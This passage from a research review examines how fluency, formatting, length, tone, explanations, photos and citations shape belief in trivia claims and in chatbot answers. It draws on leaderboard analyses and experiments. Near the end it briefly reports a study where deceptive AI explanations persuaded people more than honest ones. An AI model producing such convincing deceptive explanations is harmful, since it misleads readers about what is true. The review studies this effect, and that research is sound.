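These effects come from an extreme difference in legibility. Vogel and colleagues used web designers' contrast ratio, which runs from 1, when text and background are equally bright, to 21 for black on white. Their low-contrast statements were barely legible, with a ratio below 1.5, while their high-contrast statements were above 4.5, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. Making an already legible page a little crisper would presumably have a smaller effect.

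Vogel and colleagues suggest why contrast sometimes has more influence than it did here. In many earlier experiments, only contrast made some statements easier to process than others, and people may rely on a poor cue when they have no better one. Contrast matters less when repetition is also available. This fits the finding, from *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2015), that people who learn to distrust high contrast still trust repetition. Experiments on contrast alone may therefore overstate its importance for everyday reading, where people have many other cues.

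The proposal could also reconcile the ease explanation with the theory that repetition works by linking ideas in memory. If conceptual fluency means the ease of fitting a statement into what one already knows, it is very close to what Unkelbach and Rom call coherent references. Unkelbach and Rom also found that people processed contradictions faster but believed them less, which seems to count against the ease explanation. Vogel and colleagues reply that response times mix the ease of seeing a sentence with the ease of understanding it, and so may miss the kind of ease that affects whether people judge a statement true. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the ease explanation harder to test, because faster responses no longer count as evidence that a statement was easier in the way that affects belief.

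### Whether the comparison is fair

In comments published by the journal, the reviewers of the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues agreed that changing the colour contrast affects truth ratings less than repeating a statement does. But they argued that this does not show that conceptual fluency matters more than perceptual fluency, because the repetition in these experiments may have made statements feel much easier than the colour change did. Any fair comparison of contrast with repetition would have to match the two so that people experience equal ease from each. Otherwise, the results apply only to the particular colour change and kind of repetition tested.

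Ye and colleagues accepted the point and revised their introduction. They now write that differences in effect size may reflect how strongly each manipulation changes felt ease, and that conclusions about which type of fluency has more influence are limited to the specific context. Another reviewer objected to the revision, arguing that no data directly support attributing the gap to a difference in the manipulations' strength, and that some data suggest a separation between the two kinds of ease that strength alone does not explain.

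The experiments on truth and beauty partly answer the objection that the change in contrast was too weak to produce much feeling of ease. The change raised beauty ratings by a point or more. If it had been too weak, it should have had little effect on either judgment. A difference in strength cannot easily explain why contrast matters more for beauty and repetition matters more for truth.

However, contrast may affect beauty ratings without involving ease. Asking whether nearly invisible text is ugly or pretty is close to asking about its contrast. People may dislike the colours themselves, in which case the large effect on beauty would be weak evidence of how much ease the contrast produced. To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure how easy statements feel at several levels of contrast and after different amounts of repetition, pair contrast levels with amounts of repetition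 that feel equally easy, and then compare their effects on truth ratings.

The evidence so far supports the narrow conclusion that colour contrast, as researchers have varied it, has a small and unreliable effect on perceived truth. It does not rule out a large effect from ease of seeing. The narrow conclusion is more useful for judging polished text, because people reading on a screen rarely have to choose between clear type and type they can barely read.

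### Fonts, rhyme and wording

The evidence that easy-to-read fonts make statements seem truer is weaker than its reputation suggests. Parks and Toth (2006), which researchers often cite for this finding, found no significant overall effect of font. The effect that did appear (d = 0.12) depended on another feature of the experiment.

Fonts have clearer effects on other judgments. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes an experiment by Song and Schwarz in which people read exercise instructions or recipes in a clear or an unclear font. Those with the unclear font expected the task to take more time and skill and were less willing to do it. They took the difficulty of reading as a sign of how hard the task would be, which is different from judging whether the instructions were correct. Some researchers have used hard-to-read fonts to prompt people to think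 more carefully.

The evidence that rhyme makes a statement seem truer comes largely from McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's experiment with rhymed and unrhymed aphorisms. Rhyme is a good test in that the two versions can mean almost the same thing, as with "haste makes waste" and "hurry makes waste". But rhyme also makes a sentence sound like a proverb, and people may trust proverbs because they assume others have found them right. Rhyming aphorisms also differ greatly from the factual claims in most research on the illusory truth effect, so the result may not apply to plain prose.

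Oppenheimer reported in 2006 that readers judged writers who used needlessly long words to be less intelligent. This supports the advice to write plainly, but it does not show whether wording affects belief, because a reader can think less of an author without doubting a particular claim. Newman and colleagues addressed truth more directly in 2014, finding that people were more likely to accept claims associated with names that are easy to pronounce.

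*The Repetition-Based Truth Effect* (Schmidt, 2025) describes the most direct test of sentence structure, in experiments that varied both the grammatical complexity of statements and whether people had seen them before. Repeated statements seemed truer, as usual, but in the first two experiments simpler sentences did not seem truer than complex ones. According to the University of Marburg's page *The "Illusory Truth Effect"*, Schmidt and Heck published the work in 2024 as a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers have any results. Their null result deserves more weight than an ordinary one because the journal's decision did not depend on the results.

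Schmidt could explain the result within the ease theory only by assuming that participants had discounted ease as a sign of truth. This is plausible, since people do discount difficulty when they can see its source. But if the theory predicts an effect when people use ease and no effect when they discount it, it can fit any result unless someone specifies in advance when each will happen. Schmidt takes this as a sign that the theory is hard to falsify.

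Another way to vary ease is to ask people for either two or six reasons for or against a claim, since two usually come to mind more easily. *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* reports two preregistered experiments that did this with news headlines. People found it harder to produce six reasons than two, but the number of reasons had no reliable effect on how credible they found the headlines. Whether they argued for or against the headline had much more influence, shifting credibility by about 1.3 points. People also rated familiar headlines as more credible.

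### Photos that add no evidence

Of the ways to make a claim easier to process without repeating it, adding a photo has the best record of making it seem truer. People are somewhat more likely to accept a difficult claim when they see a related photo, even if the photo gives no evidence for it. Psychologists call this the truthiness effect. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) give the example of a claim about the liquid inside a thermometer, shown beside a photo of a thermometer that doesn't identify the liquid.

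King-Nyberg (2025), in *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, reviewed a selection of earlier studies and put the typical effect at a d of about 0.20, but warned that publication bias may have inflated it. In one of those studies, participants were more likely to accept the claim that a celebrity was alive when they saw a photo of the celebrity at work. The same photos made a separate group more likely to accept the claim that the celebrity was dead. Since a photo of someone at work is hardly evidence that the person is dead, the study suggests that people do not simply treat a photo as evidence.

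The usual explanation for why a photo can make a claim seem truer is that it makes the claim easier to understand and helps the reader imagine reasons to believe it. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people judged claims such as that shrimp prices would rise more than rose prices over three months. A photo of the first item made people more likely to accept the claim, and a photo of the second made them less likely to. On this explanation, the example claim is about shrimp, so a photo of shrimp makes it easier to understand and a photo of a rose makes it harder.

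King-Nyberg also reports six preregistered experiments, run with colleagues, that tested whether photos have more influence when people see them some time before judging the claims. The researchers thought people might discount a photo in front of them but not one they had seen earlier. Some participants immediately judged 56 trivia claims, half of which had a related photo. Others first read the claims, with or without photos, and judged them without photos after a break of several minutes.

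In the first three experiments, which had 1,000 participants in total, photos made people more likely to judge a claim true (d = 0.24, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.30). The effect was slightly but not reliably larger when the photos had come earlier. In the fourth experiment, with 202 students in a laboratory, people judged 66% of claims true when there had been a photo and 63% when there had not. This increase is small but agrees well with the earlier experiments.

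The fifth experiment, with 275 students, found no significant effect, even among the 138 who saw the photos while judging the claims. King-Nyberg attributes this to chance, since a power calculation suggested that the group needed about 255 people for a 90% chance of detecting the effect. The other students saw the photos beforehand, without any claims, and the photos had almost no influence on their later judgments (d = 0.03). A related picture may therefore have to appear together with the claim to make it more believable.

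In the fourth of these experiments, people who had read the claims earlier judged 73% of them true, compared with 56% among people seeing them for the first time. Repetition therefore added 17 percentage points, while a photo added three. The gap between the groups disappeared in the fifth experiment, when people had seen only photos in advance, which suggests that it came from reading the claims themselves. Unlike most research on repetition, the fourth experiment compared separate groups. Its effect was much larger than the five such comparisons in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues would suggest, and it weakens the case that repetition matters only when people see old and new statements side by side.

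The effect of photos, however, does seem to depend on whether people can compare claims. Newman and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment in three ways. When each person saw some claims with related photos, some with unrelated photos and some with none, related photos made claims seem truer and unrelated photos had no effect. When each person saw claims with and without photos, but the photos were either all related or all unrelated, related photos again raised belief and unrelated ones lowered it. When each person saw only one of the three types of claim, photos had no effect. King-Nyberg notes that the last design may have been too weak to detect an effect, although any effect it missed was probably small.

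The effect of a photo also varies from claim to claim. For some claims in King-Nyberg's experiments, a photo made people less likely to answer "true". A picture can make a claim easier to doubt, for instance by reminding the reader of a fact that contradicts it. Abed and colleagues found that photos influenced judgments about little-known people more than judgments about close friends or oneself, which suggests that pictures have the most influence when readers know little about the subject.

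Of the ways to make a claim easier to process without repeating it, adding a photo has the most consistent evidence of making the claim seem truer. But a photo also brings related ideas to mind, so it doesn't test ease alone. The evidence is weaker for changes that affect only a statement's look or grammar. The table rates the support for effects on perceived truth only.

| What makes the statement easier | Main kind of ease | Evidence | Support |
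|---|---|---|---|
| Related photo | Conceptual | Effects of about 0.20 to 0.25 in many experiments, but none when separate groups see only one type of claim | Good, for a small effect |
| High colour contrast | Perceptual | Small effects in 1999 and in both experiments by Vogel and colleagues; none in those by Aktepe and Heck | Mixed |
| Rhyme | Linguistic | One well-known positive experiment, with aphorisms | Mixed |
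| Easy-to-pronounce names | Linguistic | Positive results from 2014 | Mixed |
| Sudden switch from hard to easy text | Perceptual | Positive result in 2008; none in the experiments by Aktepe and Heck | Poor |
| Clear font | Perceptual | No overall effect in the study that researchers usually cite | Poor |
| Simple sentence structure | Linguistic | No effect in the first two experiments described by Schmidt | Poor |
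| Having to think of fewer reasons | Conceptual | No reliable effect on the credibility of headlines in two preregistered experiments | Poor |

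## How layout, length and wording change ratings of AI answers

Changing how a trivia statement looks has little effect on whether people believe it. AI answers can vary more, because a chatbot can answer the same question with one bare sentence or a page of headings, bullets and links. Some researchers study how these differences affect readers by analysing votes on public leaderboards, where people choose between answers from different models. Leaderboards collect huge numbers of votes, but these can't show whether polish causes a preference or just tends to come with better answers. Other researchers test for a causal effect by running experiments that change one feature of an answer and keep its accuracy the same. The most useful experiments also record whether readers ended up with the right answer.

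### What wins votes on leaderboards

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to predict how often one will beat the other. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), written by the group behind the site, adds the style of the two answers to the formula:

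P(A wins) = σ(βA − βB + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and βA and βB are the strengths of the two chatbots. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and its γ measures how much that difference helps. Because each chatbot has its own β, a chatbot that is both wordy and good does not automatically inflate the γ for length.

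LMSYS included length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases, which chatbots format with a simple markup language called markdown. It measured length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

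In LMSYS's analysis, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Between two equally strong chatbots, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has about 28% higher odds of winning (e^0.249 ≈ 1.28), so it wins 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to have more lists. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

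A year later, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) described a similar preference for length on the company's own leaderboard. The leaderboard draws on a chat application that sometimes shows users a second answer from another model. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw rates, so they may partly reflect better models writing longer answers. Users also preferred answers that had more formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought. A slow answer is no easier to read, so processing fluency can't explain this preference.

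*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the most detailed analysis, uses 137,293 votes in French from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government, and reconstructs the text that each user could see when voting. The table gives the change in the odds of winning when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All the estimates account for which model wrote each answer.

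| Feature | Estimated alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because longer answers also tend to have more bold text, headers and lists, and no statistical model can fully separate features that usually appear together. Even the estimate for bold text is modest once the other features are included. If two models were equally strong, the answer with more bold text would win about 53% of the time.

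Length matters less on Compar:IA than in the analysis by LMSYS, though the numbers are not directly comparable because LMSYS used proportional differences in length and Zilinskas and colleagues used absolute ones. Diminishing returns may also explain part of the difference. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among answers shorter than the median, but by only 6.3% among longer ones, and the median answer on Compar:IA is already 691 tokens long.

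The preference for bold text also varies with conversation length and subject. In a model with formatting features only, bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 30.1% when people voted after one question, but by 7.4% when they had asked at least two. People who continue a conversation may read more carefully, but because they chose to continue, they may also differ from other users in their questions and goals. The estimate for bold was positive in all 14 subject areas and largest for politics, law and health, where errors can do serious harm, although some of these groups are small and their order is unreliable.

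Bold text may sway users, or good models may organise their answers better. If formatting only biased ratings, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this for 38 models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability. The original ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index. The correlation fell to 0.703 after they adjusted for formatting, and to 0.635 after they also adjusted for length and language. The ranking adjusted for formatting also agreed slightly less with each of the six other benchmarks they used, though none of these differences was statistically reliable.

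This is weak evidence against the idea that formatting is only a bias, and it doesn't settle the question for individual models. In July 2026, turning on Compar:IA's style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st on its live leaderboard and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Neither was among the 38 models compared, so we can't tell from that comparison whether these moves made the ranking more accurate.

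### Changing the layout or the length

LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown. There is still little direct evidence on markdown. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a check in which two people each compared 30 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair using markdown and the other not. They preferred the markdown version in 57% of the 60 comparisons. The 95% interval runs from about 44% to 69%, so the result is compatible with no preference.

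That study mainly looked at AI models that grade other models' answers. Four of the five models picked the markdown version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the two people did. Where developers rely on such graders, markdown may get more credit than human readers would give it.

In a much larger experiment, *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) varied the page around the text. Its 606 participants saw four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. One group saw them in a copy of the ChatGPT interface, another on a Wikipedia page and a third as raw text. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well adjectives such as "accurate", "honest" and "clear" described each text.

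The interface made no reliable difference to any rating. The median for trustworthiness was 4.25 in all three groups. Reading times and comprehension errors were also similar across groups, and errors were few. The experiment was large enough to detect a small effect, so the null result is informative. But the texts had the same wording in every group, contained no headings or bullets, and were all accurate. Most participants also gave high ratings, which left little room for a more trusted interface to raise them.

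The main evidence on length comes from Mark Steyvers, Padhraic Smyth and their colleagues at the University of California, Irvine. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which people judged a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

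The researchers call this disconnect the calibration gap, the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's confidence. If a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right and the reader gives it 80%, the gap is 20 points. They also measured a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. The two gaps need separate measures because a reader can be too confident on average and still be good at spotting errors.

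Longer explanations made readers more trusting without a matching gain in the quality of the answers. This result is more relevant to the worry about polish than any leaderboard result, because it concerns readers' confidence that an answer is right, not their general preference. However, it does not isolate the effect of word count, because longer explanations usually contain more details and reasons, which readers may treat as evidence.

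### Wording and tone

The Compar:IA data offer little evidence that AI answers win more votes when they are easier to read. Zilinskas and colleagues used three standard readability scores similar to the Flesch score. After they controlled for length, formatting and vocabulary, two of the scores had no reliable relationship with votes. The third had a small one, but they did not interpret it because the scores overlap so much. Average sentence length made no reliable difference either, although answers with a larger share of long sentences did slightly worse.

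Variety of vocabulary mattered more. The researchers divided the number of different words in each stretch of 50 words by 50, then averaged the results across the answer. One standard deviation more variety raised the odds of winning by 16.8%. This estimate and the one for bold text were the most stable in the study. It is not obvious that varied vocabulary makes an answer easier to process, since repeated words are usually easier to process than new ones. Variety could also be a sign of specific content, because an answer full of technical terms and details uses more different words. The estimate stayed positive, at 13.3%, when the researchers removed capitalised words to exclude most names.

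Readability scores are crude, but an experiment can change wording more deliberately. In *LLM or Human?*, 69 people with a background in machine learning read abstracts of research papers in three versions: the authors' original, a rewrite of it in "short, direct, and complete sentences" by a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a new abstract that the model wrote from the full paper.

Readers rated the AI-rewritten abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully AI-generated ones lowest. The same model produced both, so smooth machine prose alone is not enough to win trust. Readers seem to have valued the combination of the authors' content and the model's editing. They could not reliably tell which abstracts involved AI, but their beliefs about this affected their ratings. The trust ratings do not show whether the rewritten abstracts described the research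 as accurately as the originals.

Huschens and colleagues also compared human and AI wording. Half the texts each participant read came from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, and ChatGPT wrote the other half at about the same length. The researchers found no major errors when they checked ChatGPT's texts. Participants rated ChatGPT's texts clearer, with a moderate effect (r = 0.26, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum), and slightly more engaging (r = 0.13). They also read them about 5% faster per word, without making more errors on the comprehension questions.

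However, participants rated ChatGPT's texts no more trustworthy or competent than Wikipedia's. This is one of the few experiments to record both a sign of easier processing and a judgment of trust, and only the sign of easier processing differed between the texts. Ratings were again high, which left little room for an increase, and ChatGPT's wording in early 2023 differed from that of later models. Still, with more than 600 participants, the result suggests that clearer prose in an accurate text raises ratings of clarity but little else.

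Voters also seem to notice tone. *Sentiment Control*, a follow-up by the operators of Chatbot Arena, used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them slightly more often than not, which the operators attributed to users who had asked a chatbot to insult them for fun.

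A reader may prefer a cheerful answer without believing it more than a dry one. These votes also cover creative requests and small talk, which often have no wrong answer. The operators note that they cannot rule out a link between a positive tone and better answers.

### Explanations and links

Explanations give readers reasons to weigh, as well as changing how an answer looks. The experiment by Kim and colleagues remains the most informative because it measured readers' accuracy as well as their opinions. Each participant answered eight factual questions, choosing between two answers each time, and half of the responses from the researchers' chatbot, Theta, were wrong. The responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

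Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. The increase was larger for correct answers, but the researchers did not find a reliable difference between the two increases. Agreement with wrong answers also started 11 points higher, so it had less room to rise.

Averaging the published results for correct and wrong answers gives a picture of how readers did overall.

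| Version of the answer | Readers' final answers that were right | Readers' average confidence (1 to 7) | Readers likely to ask a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 44.5% | 4.7 | 68% |
| With explanation | 47.7% | 5.4 | 28% |
| With links | 52.6% | 5.5 | 41% |
| With explanation and links | 51.5% | 5.7 | 19% |

Readers chose between two options, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Their accuracy stayed close to that level whichever version they saw, but their confidence rose by up to a full point and far fewer wanted to ask a follow-up question. The drop in follow-up questions may matter more in ordinary use than in the experiment, because asking again is one way a user might uncover an error.

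These figures depend on the share of wrong answers, which is unusually high here. If readers behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, 62.7% of their final answers would be right with a bare sentence and 72.1% with an explanation. Explanations would then help the average reader by increasing agreement with mostly correct answers, even though they made each wrong answer a little more convincing. Polish should therefore cause the most harm on questions that a chatbot often gets wrong.

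Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers revealed the error by contradicting themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Another said that skin contains more water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

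Readers agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. Without any explanation, agreement averaged about 73% across the versions with and without links. A consistent explanation thus raised agreement, while a contradictory one left it slightly lower than no explanation did. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions. Those questions may have differed from the others in how easy the wrong answer was to doubt.

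Links were the only addition that reduced agreement with wrong answers, and only some readers used them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one, while 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered them. Readers spent an average of 1.39 minutes on a wrong answer with links and 0.89 minutes on one without links or explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest that some readers found that the sources contradicted Theta and took time to resolve the conflict. In all, 45 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because the sources contradicted it. Others took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility.

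The researchers had checked that the links were real and relevant and mostly gave accurate information. Readers would have less chance to catch an error if a chatbot made up its sources or cited pages that did not support its answer.

An earlier, smaller study points in a similar direction. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, either unaided or with an AI explanation, retrieved passages, or both. There were 16 people per condition, according to Kim and colleagues. Participants who had help averaged more than 0.6 on a confidence scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgments were wrong. Those who had only retrieved passages were more confident than those who had only an explanation, so AI explanations aren't the only kind of help that makes people overconfident.

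The style of an explanation may matter less than having one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions in decisions based on census data and student data. The researchers found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. People's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy with the census data than with the student data.

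### Citations that few people check

A good test of the idea that readers respond to appearance is whether irrelevant citations raise their trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people type in ten questions of their own choice. ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences, and the participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had no citation, one or five. Each citation was a bracketed number that revealed a web address when the reader moved the mouse over it. Some participants saw addresses that a search engine had found for the answer, while others saw addresses left over from other people's questions.

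Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the citations were random. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. Readers looked at the address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had a citation, and their trust was lower when they did. Answers whose random citations had been checked had an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not reliable.

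People who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it, so the lower trust after checking does not show that checking reduces trust. Ding and colleagues interpret the result this way, drawing on a theory that defines trust as willingness not to monitor someone. With random citations, checking may also reduce trust, because a reader who finds an unrelated web page has good reason to lose confidence.

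The effect of citations on trust was also small. The published statistics imply that the number of citations explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. They also show that the main test treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave ten. Ratings by the same person tend to be similar, so the test overstates the certainty of the result. If two ratings by the same person correlated at 0.3, the test statistic would fall from 10.2 to about 2.8, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The idea that any citation raises trust is therefore plausible but less certain than its popularity suggests.

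The experiment recorded trust and checking, but not the accuracy of the answers or what people believed afterward, so it cannot show whether citations helped readers judge the answers better. The experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that citations can do this when the sources are good and at least some readers open them.

### Answers on their own and answers side by side

Leaderboard voters compare two answers, but a person using a chatbot usually sees one. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this difference matters in *Why Would You Suggest That?*. They asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters getting headline suggestions from an AI assistant. The suggestions came in 11 styles. Some had no reason, some had a reason before or after the headline, and some had a reason that the researchers had told the model to make up. In one style, the assistant only claimed to have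 thought carefully.

Participants first rated each response on its own by how much they agreed that it made sense, that it was useful and that they trusted the assistant. Style made no reliable difference to any of the three ratings, and most people agreed with all the statements for every style. Participants then ranked groups of the same responses by trustworthiness, and most differences between styles became clear. They ranked responses with an explanation above the one that only claimed careful thought, and they particularly preferred an explanation that came after the headline.

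Comparison also made people better at noticing poor explanations. They had given responses with made-up reasons and responses with honest ones similar ratings when they saw them separately, but they ranked those with made-up reasons lower. Seeing answers side by side therefore makes readers more sensitive to substance as well as style, so a preference that appears only in rankings is not necessarily superficial.

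The null result for single ratings has limits because most ratings were near 4 out of 5, which left little room for differences, and 99 people are too few to rule out small effects. Choosing a headline is also a matter of taste, so there was no wrong answer for participants to accept. In the ranking task, participants had to say which response they trusted more even if they trusted them equally, but random choices would not have produced such consistent rankings.

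Kim and colleagues' participants rated one answer at a time and still gave much higher ratings to answers with explanations. But each participant saw all the versions during the experiment, and someone who has just read a full paragraph with links is likely to find a bare sentence lacking. The difference between one sentence and a paragraph is also far larger than the difference between two styles of explanation.

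Experiments tend to find smaller effects when each person sees only one version. Huschens and colleagues showed each person one interface and found no effect on credibility, while Ding and colleagues gave each person one number of citations and found a small effect. Photos beside trivia claims also had no effect when each person saw only claims with photos or only claims without them. These studies differ in too many other ways to prove that comparing versions causes the larger effects. A direct test would give the same pairs of answers to some readers together and to others separately, then record which claims they believed.

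Until someone runs that test, leaderboard votes are a poor guide to how much a single polished answer misleads its reader, because a preference between two answers may shrink or disappear when the reader sees only one. Experiments that measured belief or reliance give better estimates. In those experiments, explanations and links had the largest and most consistent effects, and both add content that a reader can use, ignore or mistake for proof.

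## Which mechanism best explains inflated ratings of AI answers

The best explanation for the high ratings of polished answers is that readers treat the extra content as evidence. This is simpler than the usual explanation, which is that polished answers are easier to process. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026), for example, draws on earlier research to name linguistic fluency and coherence as primary shortcuts that people use when deciding whether to trust a chatbot. Ease and other explanations fit many of the same results, and how much ease adds is still unknown because hardly anyone has tested it separately. It is also not yet clear why readers respond more to explanations and links than to layout or wording.

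### Six explanations

Two of the explanations come from research on trivia. Readers may mistake how easy a polished answer is to read for a sign of truth or quality, or they may believe a claim because it is familiar, perhaps from earlier in the same answer. If familiarity is the cause, polish matters only because polished answers tend to repeat themselves.

Readers may also infer that someone took care over the text or knew the subject. Until recently, a well-organised page usually took time and skill to write, so it was reasonable to guess that the writer had also checked the facts. This inference does not depend on the text being easy to read, since readers can also make it about a dense legal opinion.

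Some of the higher ratings may be deserved, because headings and lists can help people find what they need. A longer answer also contains more reasons, and a reader who recognises one of them as true may give credit to the rest. An answer that states its conclusion without hedging may give the impression that the model knows the answer.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | One answer alone, or two side by side | New or repeated claims | True or false answers |
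|---|---|---|---|
| Felt ease | Larger effect side by side, where readers notice the difference in effort | Both gain, repeated ones more | Same gain for both |
| Familiarity | Depends on whether the reader has met the claim, not on polish | Only repeated claims gain | Same gain for both |
| Inferred care or expertise | Some effect even alone, because readers know what careless writing looks like | Same gain for both | Same gain for both |
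| Real usefulness | Higher ratings either way | New claims gain more | Readers get better at telling them apart |
| More content to agree with | Clear effect even alone | New claims gain more, because readers have few reasons of their own | Both gain if the reasons are plausible, but false answers lose if the reasons expose the error |
| Confident tone | Larger effect side by side, where a hedged answer looks weak | Same gain for both | Same gain for both |

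Comparing new claims with repeated ones isolates familiarity, and comparing true answers with false ones separates usefulness and content from the other mechanisms. But explanations based on ease of reading, inferred expertise and tone predict much the same results in every column. To tell these three apart, researchers need texts that vary them separately, such as a chatty answer that is easy to read but looks amateurish, and a formal one that looks professional but is hard to read.

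*Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that articles by language models were more complex and harder to read than those by humans, and scored slightly lower on certainty. If readers trust text like this, easy wording and a confident tone are unlikely reasons.

### How well each explanation fits

Ease of reading explains inflated ratings poorly in experiments that change it without adding much content. Huschens and colleagues found that people read ChatGPT's texts faster than Wikipedia's and rated them clearer, but did not trust them more. In *Personalized to Persuade*, warmth and personal context together raised the Flesch reading ease score of the chatbot's answers substantially, from 26.4 to 44.3, but neither readability nor length predicted the outcome the researchers modelled.

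Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested ease of reading against quality in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*. They had 306 people judge AI translations shown beside the source text. One version of each translation aimed to be easy to read, and the researchers had revised the other to keep more of the source's content. If ease drives ratings, people should rate the readable version higher, especially when the source is difficult and they have little else to judge by.

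In Mao and colleagues' study, participants rated the more faithful of two translations higher for simple stories, but their ratings did not reliably differ for complex literary and philosophical prose. The study did not measure how easy the translations felt to read, and with the complex prose, a preference for easy reading may have cancelled out a preference for accuracy. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ease dominates people's judgments.

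Clumsy prose may reduce users' trust in a system, while making good prose smoother adds little. Mao and colleagues cite work by Martindale and Carpuat, who found that users reacted strongly to clumsy machine translation but were much less sensitive to smooth translations that lost some of the meaning. Nearly all chatbot answers are now fluent, so fluency cannot explain much of the difference in their ratings.

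Some evidence suggests that people rate AI answers highly because they infer care or expertise behind them. Ding and colleagues found slightly higher trust in answers with irrelevant citations, which add nothing useful but look scholarly. The preference for slow-loading answers on Scale AI's leaderboard also fits this explanation. Other results fit both inferred care and ease of reading. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people trusted an AI writing tool's text more when it appeared on screen in normal order, whether at slow, medium or fast speed, than when it appeared in backwards or random order. Text that appears backwards is harder to follow, but it also makes the tool look faulty.

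The evidence on belief best supports the content explanation. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but not when the explanations contradicted themselves, so readers were responding at least partly to what the explanations said. One of their interviewees said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more she could rely on it. A broad enough notion of conceptual fluency could also cover the experiment's result, since self-contradictory explanations are harder to make sense of, but ease would then mean the same thing as the reader's judgment that the reasons hold together.

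*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) also points to content as the explanation. Its 1,199 participants rated 20 statements for truth, received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Deceptive explanations convinced people more than honest ones did. A language model wrote both kinds, so they probably didn't differ much in how easy they were to read. The deceptive explanations may have sounded more confident or given neater reasons than the truth allowed.

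People probably prefer formatted answers partly because they are more useful, since adjusting Compar:IA's ranking for formatting did not bring it closer to independent tests. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, however, explanations raised readers' confidence far more than their accuracy. There is good evidence that people vote for cheerful answers, but little evidence that a confident tone makes them believe a false one.

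### What would show that ease is the cause

A convincing test would vary ease alone. Researchers could take one answer and write a second version with the same claims, reasons, links and number of words, but with longer sentences and rarer words. Each reader would see one version, report how easy it felt, and judge how likely the answer is to be correct. Two equations describe the results:

ease = constant + a × polish

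rating = constant + b × ease + c × polish

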